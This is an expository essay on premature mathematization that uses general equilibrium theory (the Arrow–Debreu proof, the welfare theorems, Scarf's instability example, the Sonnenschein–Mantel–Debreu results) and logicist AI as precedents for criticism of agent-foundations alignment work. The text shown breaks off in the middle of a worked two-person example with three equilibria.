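# Premature mathematization in economics and logicist AI as precedents for alignment theory

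## What premature mathematization means

Premature mathematization, or premature formalization, means fixing a mathematical framework for a subject before anyone knows which of its features matter, so that researchers end up studying what the framework can express. Critics describe this as happening in stages. Researchers in a young field first agree on a notation, such as a list of goods, a price for each, and a formula for how much people want to buy at those prices. Some questions are easy to express in this notation, such as whether any set of prices would leave no good unsold and no buyer disappointed. These become the field's main problems, and researchers build careers on proving theorems about them. Fewer people ask questions that the notation can't express, such as how a shopkeeper discovers what to charge. A generation later, students learn the subject from the theorems, and hardly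 anyone checks whether the theorems describe how real shops work.

The example comes from general equilibrium theory, the part of economics that studies prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Léon Walras wrote the problem as a system of equations in the nineteenth century, and economists proved in the 1950s that such prices exist under stated assumptions.

Logicist AI was a research programme, begun in the late 1950s, to write an agent's knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and have a machine derive the agent's actions mainly by deduction. Researchers soon ran into difficulties that arose from the notation. One was the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

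Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work on how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Critics who accuse it of premature mathematization mostly mean one branch, agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical account of reasoning and goal pursuit. They say this branch repeats the mistake of the economists and the logicists, and its defenders answer that the cases differ.

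The mathematician Jacob Schwartz made the general charge in a short 1962 essay, "The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science". He founded the computer science department at New York University's Courant Institute and wrote two books on economic theory. Tragesser (1998), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics*, recommended reading the essay alongside the physicist Eugene Wigner's more positive one on what mathematics does for science. Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019), a post on an economics blog, quotes Schwartz's essay at length. Schwartz argued that the work of applying a theorem fixes a person's point of view, so that they stop seeing whatever is not a variable in the equations. His example was the hydrogen atom. The Schrödinger equation for it leaves out spin and relativistic effects, and the corrected equation is itself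 an approximation to a larger theory. Physicists sense the missing terms and do not take the equation's technical details too seriously. Schwartz thought that mathematicians lack this habit, and that the social sciences suffer most as a result, because the usual product there is "bad theory with a mathematical passport".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a similar warning in the first chapter of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that gave economists their axioms of rational choice. They wrote that exact methods are pointless where the concepts are unclear, and that economists had nothing like Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets, on which Kepler and Newton could build. But they rejected the view that human affairs resist mathematics in principle, so their objection was to using it too early. One of their examples also counts against the idea that good data must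 always come first. Physicists learned to measure heat and temperature precisely as a result of the mathematical theory of heat, and their earlier measurements were poorer than those economists have of prices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern advised starting with small, clearly stated problems, as mechanics started with falling bodies, and widening the field from there.

### Three complaints

Critics of a mathematical theory often conflate three complaints that each need their own evidence: that its assumptions are false, that it predicts nothing, and that it crowds out other work.

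To challenge a conclusion that rests on a false assumption, a critic has to show that replacing the assumption with a more accurate one changes the conclusion by enough to matter for the purpose at hand. Showing only that the assumption is false is usually easy and usually settles little, because the people who made it knew it was false. Galileo's law of fall, for example, assumes a vacuum, which introduces little error for a cannonball dropped through air but a large error for a feather. Psychologists have found that people's choices shift with the wording of a question and that losses weigh on them more than equal gains. Those findings refute the claim that each person chooses consistently, but it takes further work to determine whether they undermine a claim about the price of wheat.

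The complaint that a theory predicts nothing means that it lacks empirical content because it rules nothing out. The best evidence for this complaint is a proof that the theory is compatible with every possible observation of some kind. Weaker evidence is a long record of supporters explaining each surprise after the event. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report an example of the stronger kind in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Someone who sees only a person's behaviour cannot tell whether the person is trying to satisfy her preferences or has the opposite preferences and is trying to frustrate them, and favouring simpler explanations does not settle which is true. A defender can answer the complaint by naming one observation that the theory rules out.

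The complaint that an assumption is false conflicts with the complaint that it has no empirical content, because an experiment can refute an assumption only if the assumption rules something out. A critic can still make the two complaints at different levels, since a theory may make false assumptions about each consumer and yet imply almost nothing about the market as a whole. Uneasy Money makes roughly this double complaint about Walras's theory. It calls the theory too general because economists cannot specify the form of most of its equations without very special assumptions, and too special because those assumptions are approximations at best.

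Crowding out is a complaint about researchers, and it could apply even to a theory with true assumptions and sharp predictions. The evidence for it is in what journals accept, whom departments hire and what students have to learn. The strongest case would be a problem that people in the field recognized and had some workable way to study, but dropped because it did not fit the notation. The complaint would be weaker if work outside the framework had flourished anyway, or if nobody could make progress on the neglected problem, with or without mathematics. This complaint is the hardest to establish because it depends on a comparison with research that nobody did.

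### Idealization

To assess the complaint about false assumptions, we need to know why scientists make them. An idealization is an assumption that a modeller knows is false but makes to keep a problem tractable, whether or not they plan to relax it later. Mäki (2019) points out in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* that idealizations typically set some quantity to an extreme value such as zero or infinity. Because the falsehood is deliberate, it is neither a mistake nor a lie, and a modeller who eventually removes it does so for some reason other than discovering that it is false.

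Suppose a block slides down a plane tilted at 30 degrees. Without friction, it accelerates at g·sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall, 9.8 m/s², and θ is the angle of the slope. This comes to 4.9 m/s². With friction, the acceleration is g·(sin θ − μ·cos θ), where μ measures how rough the contact is. It is about 4.5 m/s² for μ = 0.05 and about 4.8 m/s² for μ = 0.01. If μ is above roughly 0.58, a block set down at rest stays where it is.

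An engineer designing a parcel chute may assume a frictionless plane at first and add friction in the next draft. Mäki calls this an early-step assumption. The modeller implicitly promises to add friction later, but may not do so. A physicist who wants to know what gravity contributes to the motion can make the same assumption without that promise. She excludes friction to examine gravity alone, much as an experimenter controls for other influences in a laboratory, and putting everything back would defeat her purpose. It is therefore a mistake to ask when the physicist will add friction, or to excuse the engineer's unfinished draft as a study of gravity.

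A modeller who isolates a cause still has to check that real cases approach the idealized one as the omitted factors shrink. The frictionless plane is informative about real planes because the acceleration approaches 4.9 m/s² as friction decreases. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that in some models the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour anywhere near it. The standard examples come from the theory of phase transitions, such as boiling.

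Philosophers disagree about how much checking to ask for. Some hold that many idealizations are permanent and that scientists have no interest in removing them. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) reply that this objection works only against the impossible demand that modellers work back to a complete description of the world. Partial checks are common in physics, from which they draw their cases. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom ignored relativity. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativistic motion, recovered Bohr's results for slow electrons, and predicted a fine splitting of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum. His version still treated the proton as featureless and kept other false assumptions, but correcting one of them taught physicists more about where Bohr's model could be trusted.

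In economics it is not always clear which kind of assumption is being made. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximize profit by comparing it with the assumption of a vacuum in Galileo's law. Mäki thinks that Friedman paired the wrong things. The vacuum assumption removes a disturbance, whereas profit maximization is the cause that the economist wants to isolate. Its counterpart in Galileo's law is therefore gravity, and the counterpart of the vacuum is the assumption that firms have no other motives. This makes profit maximization harder to defend, because a physicist may leave out the air if its effect is small, but gravity must be real, and so must the profit motive. On Mäki's reading, John Stuart Mill had accepted this requirement in 1836, when he argued that the desire for wealth really is among the strongest and steadiest motives in economic life.

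### The rational agent

The cause that economists isolate most often is rational choice, which they define exactly. A rational agent has consistent preferences and picks the option with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that the second condition follows from the first if "consistent" means that the preferences satisfy four axioms.

The axioms concern lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities are objective chances, like those of a fair die. As Demski, a researcher in alignment theory, lists them, the axioms come to this:

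- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative, should she miss, is the same in both lotteries.

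According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

The zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

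Suppose that Anna can win 100 dollars, 40 dollars or nothing. We can choose the scale, so let u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0. To find u(40), we ask her what chance of 100 dollars, with nothing otherwise, would be just as good to her as 40 dollars for certain. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a chance exists. If she answers 60 per cent, then u(40) = 0.6. (A 60 per cent chance of 100 dollars pays 60 dollars on average, so she would accept 20 dollars less on average to avoid the risk. The axioms allow this.) Now suppose she can choose between 40 dollars for certain and a ticket with a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, a 20 per cent chance of 40 dollars and a 30 per cent chance of nothing. The ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.62, which is more than 0.6, so she takes the ticket.

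The axioms give the same answer without the formula, and the steps sketch the proof. Anna is indifferent between 40 dollars and a 60 per cent chance of 100 dollars, so by independence she does not mind if someone replaces the 40-dollar prize in the ticket with that chance. The ticket then gives her a 62 per cent chance of 100 dollars (50 per cent plus 60 per cent of 20 per cent) and otherwise nothing. The certain 40 dollars is worth a 60 per cent chance of the same prize. Independence also implies that a larger chance of the better prize is better, so by transitivity she prefers the ticket to the certain 40 dollars.

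This holds even if Anna never calculates anything, because her utilities only summarize her preferences. The axioms also don't specify which outcomes an agent must prefer, so an agent who would rather have nothing than 100 dollars can satisfy all four.

### Describing, prescribing and building

Suppose Anna says 60 per cent but then turns down the ticket and takes the 40 dollars. Where the error lies depends on what the model was for. If an economist was using it to describe her behaviour, the model is wrong about Anna. If a decision theorist was using it to say how people ought to choose, either Anna has made a mistake or one of the axioms is not a requirement of reason, and we can't tell which from her refusal. If Anna is a program that an engineer wrote to maximize expected utility, the program has a bug.

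Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the model fails both as a description and as a prescription. It fails as a description, they argue, because people settle for options that are good enough and rely on rules of thumb, and because many everyday decisions would take an impossible amount of computation to solve optimally. In their view it fails as a prescription because a rational agent need not satisfy the axioms. They count the design of AI systems as part of the prescriptive question, but it should be treated separately, because a specification can be unreasonable as advice to people and still work as a plan for a machine. Critics of such a specification have to argue that nobody can build the machine, or that nobody should want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer engineers an alternative, which is to build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but can't be represented by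 a single utility function.

People easily confuse these uses when they discuss AI. An engineer who writes a utility function into a program is specifying a machine. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will conform to expected utility theory, even though people do not. Researchers who expect a system to behave as if it had a utility function, though nobody wrote one in, are describing a machine that does not exist yet, and they need evidence about how such systems turn out.

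## Economics becomes an axiomatic science, 1944 to 1960

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe one person choosing among lotteries. In an economy, millions of people affect one another's choices through prices. Between 1944 and 1960, a small group of economists built an equally exact theory of how those choices fit together. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983), Gérard Debreu took the 1944 publication of *Theory of Games* as the symbolic start of the period.

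Debreu joined the Cowles Commission, a research institute at the University of Chicago, in June 1950. He had studied in Paris under the influence of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who were rebuilding their subject from axioms. He recalled that Walras's case for the existence of an equilibrium could not satisfy someone with that training. Walras had observed that his system had as many equations as unknowns, but this does not guarantee a solution. For example, x² + 1 = 0 is one equation in one unknown, and no real number solves it. A system can also have a solution that makes no economic sense, such as a negative price. Abraham Wald gave the first proper existence proofs, for special cases, in Vienna in 1935 and 1936, but they attracted so little attention that nobody returned to the problem until the early 1950s.

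Two proofs then appeared in the same year. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu, who had begun working separately, wrote one of them together. Lionel McKenzie, at Duke University, proved a similar theorem for a model of world trade.

### The Arrow–Debreu model

*Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) starts from a finite list of commodities. The same good at another place or date counts as a different commodity, so wheat in Chicago in May and wheat in Chicago in June have separate prices. Each consumer has an endowment (the goods she owns at the start), a share in the profits of firms, and preferences over everything she might consume. Each firm has a set of production plans that its technology allows. Consumers and firms all take prices as given, which economists call perfect competition.

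Only relative prices matter, because if every price doubles, so does every income, and people can afford the same goods as before. Arrow and Debreu therefore scale prices to add up to 1. The set of all prices scaled this way is called the price simplex, which is a line segment for two goods and a triangle for three.

A competitive equilibrium is a price list p* together with a plan for every firm and consumer, such that:

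- each firm's plan earns the highest profit it can at p*;
- each consumer's plan is the best she can afford at p*;
- no good is in excess demand, and any good left over has a price of zero.

Suppose Anna owns 8 loaves of bread and 2 bottles of wine, Ben owns 2 loaves and 4 bottles, and each spends half their income on each good. Let a loaf cost p and a bottle 1 − p. Their joint income is 10p + 6(1 − p), so the excess demand for bread is

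z = [5p + 3(1 − p)]/p − 10 = 3(1 − p)/p − 5.

This is zero at p = 3/8, where Anna sells Ben two and a third loaves for 1.4 bottles.

We could have shown that such a price exists without solving for it. When bread is nearly free, excess demand for it is large, and when wine is nearly free, bread goes unsold. Excess demand changes continuously in between, so it must pass through zero. The wine market then clears too, because Anna and Ben together spend exactly what they earn. With thousands of goods this argument fails, because a change in one price shifts demand in all the other markets, and there is no longer a single relative price to vary.

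### The proof

Arrow and Debreu used a fixed-point theorem for the general case. If a rule moves each point of a set to a point in the same set, a fixed point is one that the rule leaves where it is. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that a continuous rule always has a fixed point if the set is closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, if you lay a street map on the ground in the town it depicts, some point on the map lies exactly above the place it represents.

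In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to rules that assign to each point a whole set of points. Economists need this version because a firm or consumer may have several equally good plans. John Nash used it in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria, and Arrow and Debreu modeled the economy as something like a game. Their proof runs as follows.

1. *Name the players.* They are the consumers, the firms, and a fictitious "market participant" who sets prices. Consumers choose the best plan they can afford and firms choose the most profitable plan. The price-setter chooses p from the simplex to make p·z as large as possible, where z lists the excess demand for every good and p·z is its total value.
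2. *Bound the choices.* Kakutani's theorem needs a bounded set, and a firm could plan to produce any amount. But resources are finite and nobody can produce something from nothing, so all the plans that the economy could carry out fit inside a large box. The players may choose only within it.
3. *Apply the theorem.* For each combination of choices, collect every player's best replies to what the others are doing. This gives a rule of the kind Kakutani studied, and at its fixed point everyone is already making a best reply.
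4. *Show that no good is short.* Nobody spends more than her income, and adding up the budgets gives p*·z* ≤ 0. The price-setter could have given good h a price of 1 and every other good a price of 0, for a payoff equal to the excess demand for h. Since p* is already his best choice, the excess demand for h is at most p*·z*, so it is not positive. This holds for every good.
5. *Remove the box.* Suppose a consumer could afford a better plan outside the box. Convexity implies that a small step towards that plan would already improve on her present one. The small step stays inside the box, so she would have taken it.
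6. *Show that unsold goods are free.* Consumers always want more of something, so they spend everything and p*·z* = 0. No term in this sum is positive, so every term is zero, and any good left over must have a price of zero.

The price-setter's behavior resembles the law of supply and demand, since he gains by raising the prices of scarce goods. Arrow and Debreu noted the resemblance but said it was not why they chose his payoff. They chose it because it makes step 4 work. Debreu's *Theory of Value* (1959) gave a simpler proof that studies excess demand directly instead of using the game. Debreu, David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido had each found this approach independently.

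### What the assumptions do

Convex preferences mean that if a consumer prefers A to B, she also prefers any mixture of the two to B. Suppose Clara enjoys wine or beer with dinner but hates having some of each, so she buys only whichever is cheaper. If she is the only customer and the shop stocks both, there are no prices at which both sell out. Later theorists found that the convexity assumption matters much less in a large economy, where some consumers like Clara can buy wine while others buy beer. As Debreu (1991) explained in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, averaging over a very large number of consumers, each negligible relative to the whole economy, produces a convex set even if the individual sets are not convex.

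The corresponding assumption about firms rules out increasing returns to scale. At fixed prices, a firm whose costs per unit keep falling as it grows will either shut down or want to expand without limit. Averaging helps little here, because a firm that gains so much from size tends to become large enough to influence prices.

Arrow and Debreu also assumed that every consumer could survive on less than she owns of every good, and so had some of each to sell. They called this "clearly unrealistic". Without it, a consumer's income could vanish when the price of one good falls to zero. What she can afford could then change abruptly, and the proof requires continuity. Their second theorem assumes only that everyone can supply some kind of labour that always adds to the output of something people want. This assumption can fail if each worker needs a machine and there are too few machines. Some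 workers then remain unemployed at any positive wage, but nobody offers to work at a zero wage, so no equilibrium exists. Arrow and Debreu linked this case to structural unemployment.

The model's most demanding assumption follows from its definition of a commodity. In 1953 Arrow defined a good partly by the event in which the seller must deliver it, and Debreu built this into *Theory of Value*. An umbrella delivered in London next Friday if it rains is therefore a different commodity from the same umbrella delivered if it stays dry. The model then requires a market for every good at every date and in every contingency, all open at the start, when people make all the trades of their lifetimes. If delivery can depend on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, 1,000 goods at 100 dates require about 100 million markets. Real economies have some of these, such as insurance and futures markets,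 but there is no market for a haircut in 2040 to be provided only if the buyer has lost her job by then.

### The welfare theorems

Proving that an equilibrium exists mattered to economists partly because they already had two theorems relating equilibrium to Pareto optimality. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no rearrangement can make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal. To see why, suppose another allocation made everyone better off. Each person's new bundle must cost more than her income at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise she would have bought it. The new allocation therefore costs more than everyone's income combined. That income is the most that the economy's resources and output can be worth at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the new allocation. The argument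 still works if the change benefits only some people and leaves the rest as well off as before, provided that consumers always want more of something.

The second welfare theorem is that, under suitable conditions, including convexity, every Pareto-optimal allocation is a competitive equilibrium at some prices if people start with the right incomes. The proof is geometric. It uses the set of all total endowments that could keep everyone at least as well off as in the chosen allocation. The economy's actual endowment lies on the boundary of this set. If the set is convex, a plane touches it at that point with the whole set on one side, and the tilt of the plane gives the prices.

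The first theorem expressed Adam Smith's idea that people who decide independently can bring about a social optimum in a form that economists could prove. The second suggested that a government could pursue fairness by redistributing what people own and leaving prices to the market, as long as it did not tax anything that people could change to avoid the tax. Neither theorem implies that a market outcome is fair, because an allocation that gives Anna everything and Ben nothing can be Pareto optimal.

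Debreu said in 1991 that the first welfare theorem "uses no assumption". He could say so because the definition of equilibrium already includes price-taking and a market for everything people care about. If a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing and nobody trades in clean air, the theorem does not apply.

### What the proof leaves open

Knowing that market-clearing prices exist doesn't explain how an economy would reach them. Walras imagined a process of groping, or *tâtonnement*. An announcer calls out prices, people report what they would buy and sell, and he raises the price of whatever is short and lowers the price of whatever is left over. Nobody trades until every market clears. Arrow and Debreu did not study whether this process leads to market-clearing prices, because doing so would have required a theory of how prices move.

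Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that the process reaches equilibrium if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases demand for the others. Herbert Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) showed that the process can fail to reach equilibrium without such a condition. In a simple version of his example, Anna owns one unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. Ben owns one unit of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine. Clara owns one unit of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. Equal prices clear all three markets.

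If bread costs 2 and cheese and wine cost 1 each, Anna can afford two-thirds of a unit of each of her goods, Ben half a unit and Clara a third. Total demand is then 1 for bread, 7/6 for cheese and 5/6 for wine. The announcer therefore raises the price of cheese, lowers the price of wine and leaves bread alone, although bread is the good whose price differs from the others. If he moves each price in proportion to excess demand, the product of the three prices stays at 2 and the sum of their squares stays at 6. The prices are equal at equilibrium, but three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 have a product of about 2.8, so the prices circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

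*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory test of Scarf's example, in which people traded in a double auction without waiting for all the markets to clear. Average prices converged when the model predicted convergence, and circled in the predicted direction when it didn't. A theory of how prices adjust can therefore have empirical content that a proof that an equilibrium exists lacks.

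The 1954 paper also left open whether there is only one equilibrium. If there are several, the theory does not determine which prices people will pay. According to Debreu, economists had recognized by the late 1960s that the conditions guaranteeing a single equilibrium were too strong. He proved in 1970 that if demand is smooth, equilibria are at least separate from one another in all but a negligible set of economies. Theorems about excess demand in the 1970s then gave economists less reason to expect stronger results from the general theory.

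### Friedman's defence of false assumptions

Many of the model's assumptions are plainly false, but the profession already had a general defence of false assumptions. In his 1953 essay, Friedman argued that economists should judge a hypothesis by whether its predictions about what it is meant to explain are accurate enough for the purpose. He added that an important hypothesis explains a great deal with very little, so it must ignore most circumstances and will look wildly inaccurate as a description.

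Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, though he may know no mathematics. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they calculated their costs and revenues and maximized their expected returns. A manager may follow habit or guesswork, but firms whose habits come close to maximizing will prosper and grow, while the others lose money and eventually close. Friedman cited as direct evidence the many applications in which nobody had contradicted the hypothesis, but he conceded that this evidence was very hard to document.

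The main objection is that an economist cannot learn from past success where the predictions will stop working, but may learn it by checking the assumptions. Suppose the billiard player moves to a table with slower cloth. A player who really used formulas would change one number and carry on, while one who learned by practice would miss for a while. The "as if" hypothesis predicted both kinds of player equally well on the old table, so we have to find out which kind he is before we know whether to trust it on the new one. Economists face the same problem when a government asks about a tax that no firm has ever paid, because competition has not yet removed the firms that respond badly to it. Friedman held that the conditions under which a hypothesis works are part of the hypothesis, and that economists revise them with experience. That is reasonable, but they would then learn about the tax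 only after the forecast had failed.

Even if Friedman's defence is sound, it suits theories that make predictions. The existence theorem does not predict any price or quantity, so it has no record of success to set against its false assumptions. Arrow and Debreu's stated reason for proving it was that a model can't describe an economy if its equations contradict one another. This is a sound reason, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the economy. In the same essay, Friedman complained that the difficulty of testing had encouraged economists to retreat into "purely formal or tautological analysis".

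### Form and content

Debreu defended the theory by separating its mathematical form from its economic interpretation. Under this approach, an economist chooses basic concepts, such as commodity and price, states assumptions about them, and derives conclusions by reasoning that Debreu, in his Nobel lecture, called "disconnected from any intended interpretation of the primitive concepts". In his 1991 address, Debreu described an "acid test" of removing all the economic interpretations from an article and seeing whether the mathematics stands on its own. He thought few articles in the leading theory journals of the late 1930s would pass.

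Axiomatization let economists reuse theorems. Once Arrow redefined a commodity to include the event in which the seller delivers it, every result about an economy without uncertainty also applied to an economy with uncertainty. Explicit assumptions also make it easier to see where a theorem does not apply, as with a firm whose unit costs keep falling as output grows. The existence proofs prepared the way for Scarf's methods of computing equilibria, which economists later used in applied models.

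The proof is equally valid whether or not anyone has ever traded an umbrella that the seller delivers only if it rains, so an economist who checks the mathematics won't learn from it that most of the markets it assumes don't exist. Schwartz's physicists take the hydrogen equation loosely because they keep the atom in mind as they use it, whereas an economist who follows Debreu has to stop thinking about the economy while proving the theorem and remember to return to it afterwards.

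Debreu argued in 1991 that economists must insist on logical consistency because they lack the secure experimental base that physicists have. Physicists, he said, can knowingly break the rules of mathematical deduction because experiments will expose their errors. This is a good argument for being careful, but consistency does not supply the evidence that experiments would have provided.

Debreu also acknowledged that a theorist's mathematical training influences which questions he chooses, and that referees and hiring committees with the same training reward him for those choices. To show how far mathematics had spread, he counted pages in the *American Economic Review*. In 1940, less than 3 per cent of its refereed pages included even rudimentary mathematical expressions. In 1990, nearly 40 per cent included mathematics, and it was more elaborate. Exploring Economics, a teaching website,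 reports that the share of articles using algebra in that journal and the *Economic Journal* rose from 10 per cent in 1930 to 75 per cent in 1980. These shares are higher than Debreu's partly because a whole article counts if it contains a single formula.

Neither count separates axiomatic theory from statistics or routine algebra. Debreu's figures on people are more direct evidence of whether mathematics crowded out other work, because professors decide whom to hire and what students must learn. In 13 leading American economics departments, Fellows of the Econometric Society, an association for mathematical and statistical economics, made up less than 1 per cent of the professors in 1940 and close to 50 per cent in 1990. By 1990, all 13 departments required or strongly recommended calculus and linear algebra for admission to graduate study. These figures show that mathematical economists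 had gained influence over the field, but not which problems, if any, economists stopped working on as a result.

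## The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu results, 1972 to 2004

How many equilibria an economy has, and whether prices move towards one of them, depends on how excess demand varies with prices. Economists who hoped to prove that there is normally a single stable equilibrium needed excess demand to be well behaved, and they tried to derive this from the assumption that every consumer is rational. In papers from 1972 and 1973, Hugo Sonnenschein asked what this assumption implies about excess demand in a market as a whole, and by 1974 he, Rolf Mantel and Debreu had established that it implies almost nothing.

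### The theorem

Let p be the list of prices and z(p) the list of excess demands at those prices. If people with convex preferences trade goods that they already own, and always want more of something, then z has three properties:

- *Continuity.* A small change in prices changes excess demand only slightly.
- *Homogeneity of degree zero.* For any positive number λ, z(λp) = z(p), because only relative prices matter.
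- *Walras's law.* At all prices, p·z(p) = 0, because people spend exactly what they earn. This holds even when the markets don't clear.

Sonnenschein wanted to know whether rationality adds anything to this list. Debreu (1974) gave the definitive answer in *Excess demand functions*. With n goods and any small positive number ε, his theorem covers the prices at which no good's price is less than a fraction ε of the sum of all the prices. For any function z on these prices that has the three properties, there is an economy of n consumers, each with continuous and strictly convex preferences and a desire for more of every good, whose excess demand equals z at all of these prices. Mantel's earlier version needed twice as many consumers as goods.

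For example, in an economy with only bread and wine, we can draw any continuous curve for the excess demand for bread as the price of a loaf rises from a hundredth to a hundred times the price of a bottle. Some pair of perfectly rational consumers would produce that curve, whether it crosses zero nine times or never.

### Debreu's construction

Debreu proved the theorem by building the consumers. By homogeneity, we can scale p to make the squares of the prices add up to 1. Let eᵢ be one unit of good i and nothing else, and suppose that at prices p consumer i makes the net trade

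bᵢ(p) = eᵢ − pᵢp.

She buys some of good i and sells some of every other good. Her sales exactly cover the purchase, because p·bᵢ(p) = pᵢ − pᵢ = 0.

We need to check that a rational person could trade like this at all prices. Suppose that at some other prices p′ she could have afforded the trade bᵢ(p) but chose bᵢ(p′) instead. Affording it means that p′·bᵢ(p) ≤ 0, or p′ᵢ ≤ pᵢ(p·p′). For two different price lists scaled in this way, p·p′ is less than 1, so good i must be cheaper at p′ than at p. She therefore reveals a preference for one trade over another only if good i was cheaper when she chose the first than when she chose the second. Her choices are consistent because the price of good i falls with each step to a preferred trade, so a chain of these preferences can't return to its starting point.

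They remain consistent if we multiply each trade by a positive number βᵢ(p) that varies with prices, because changing the size of a trade doesn't affect whether the consumer could afford it at other prices. To reproduce a given z, we set βᵢ(p) = zᵢ(p) + θpᵢ, with θ large enough to make every βᵢ positive. When we add up the consumers' trades, the θ terms cancel, leaving z − (p·z)p, which equals z by Walras's law.

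Suppose bread costs 0.6 and wine 0.8, and that at these prices z = (−4, 3), meaning that consumers together want to sell 4 loaves and buy 3 bottles. Then b₁ = (0.64, −0.48) and b₂ = (−0.48, 0.36). With θ = 10, the multipliers are 2 and 11. The first consumer buys 1.28 loaves and sells 0.96 bottles, and the second sells 5.28 loaves and buys 3.96 bottles. Together they sell 4 loaves and buy 3 bottles, which matches z. To finish the proof, Debreu had to show that continuous and convex preferences could produce such choices. The consumers also need endowments large enough to cover what they sell.

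The theorem excludes prices near zero because, as pᵢ shrinks, the construction may need θ to grow without limit to keep βᵢ positive. Excess demand also has more structure near zero prices. According to *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (Castro and Gothen, 2025), if the price of one good falls to zero while other prices stay fixed, excess demand for that good must grow without limit, and excess demand for the others must stay bounded. Because the theorem excludes prices near zero, it doesn't contradict the proof that an equilibrium exists. If we draw a bread curve that never crosses zero, the economy that produces it still has an equilibrium at some price outside the range we drew.

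The behaviour at the edge also implies that the number of equilibria is odd, apart from exceptional cases. Castro and Gothen prove that this number is almost always finite for broad classes of economies. They also extend the theorem to all positive prices for economies close to one in which consumers spend fixed shares of income on each good. Whether it extends in general is still open.

### How wealth effects spoil the sum

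Each of Debreu's consumers is consistent, yet their combined behaviour can be unlike that of any consistent person. The reason becomes clear if we split one person's response to a price change into two parts. When the price of good j rises slightly, her excess demand for good i changes at the rate

∂zᵢ/∂pⱼ = sᵢⱼ − zⱼ·∂xᵢ/∂m.

The term sᵢⱼ is the substitution effect, which is how she would respond if she were compensated for the price change. Rationality restricts this term. For instance, sᵢᵢ is never positive, so a compensated rise in the price of bread never leads her to buy more bread. The other term is the wealth effect, where zⱼ is the amount of good j that she buys, or minus the amount that she sells, and ∂xᵢ/∂m is how much more of good i she would buy with a little more income. A baker gets richer when the price of bread rises, so she may keep more bread for herself.

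The restrictions on substitution effects still hold when we add people together, because a sum of numbers that are never positive is never positive. The same isn't true of wealth effects. Each person's wealth effect is her excess demand for good j times ∂xᵢ/∂m, the change in her demand for good i per unit of extra money, and rationality doesn't require different people to spend extra money in similar ways. If everybody did spend it in the same way, ∂xᵢ/∂m would be a common factor, and the wealth effects would add up to ∂xᵢ/∂m times the total excess demand for good j, which is zero at equilibrium. The market would then respond to small price changes as one rational person does. It can fail to do so because people spend extra money differently.

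### An economy with three equilibria

Two people are enough to show the effect. Suppose Anna owns 2 loaves of bread and r bottles of wine, while Ben owns r loaves and 2 bottles, where r = 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9), or about 0.772. If x₁ is the number of loaves a person consumes and x₂ the number of bottles, their utilities are

Anna: x₁ − x₂^(−8)/8

Ben: −x₁^(−8)/8 + x₂.

Let q = p₁/p₂, the price of a loaf in bottles. Anna buys wine until the marginal utility of another bottle, x₂^(−9), equals its price in loaves, 1/q. She therefore wants q^(1/9) bottles regardless of her income, and takes the rest of her income in bread. By the same reasoning, Ben wants q^(−1/9) loaves and takes the rest in wine, which gives him 2 + rq − q^(8/9) bottles. There are 2 + r bottles in all, so the wine market clears when

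q^(1/9) + rq − q^(8/9) = r.

By Walras's law the bread market then clears as well. Three price ratios solve the equation:

- At q = 1, the left side is 1 + r − 1 = r.
- At q = 2, it is 2^(1/9) + 2r − 2^(8/9) = 2r − r = r.
- At q = 1/2, it is 2^(−1/9) + r/2 − 2^(−8/9). The first and last terms together come to half of 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9), which is r/2, so the total is again r.

| Price of a loaf in bottles | Anna's loaves | Anna's bottles | Ben's loaves | Ben's bottles |
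|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.692 | 0.926 | 1.080 | 1.846 |
| 1 | 1.772 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.772 |
| 2 | 1.846 | 1.080 | 0.926 | 1.692 |

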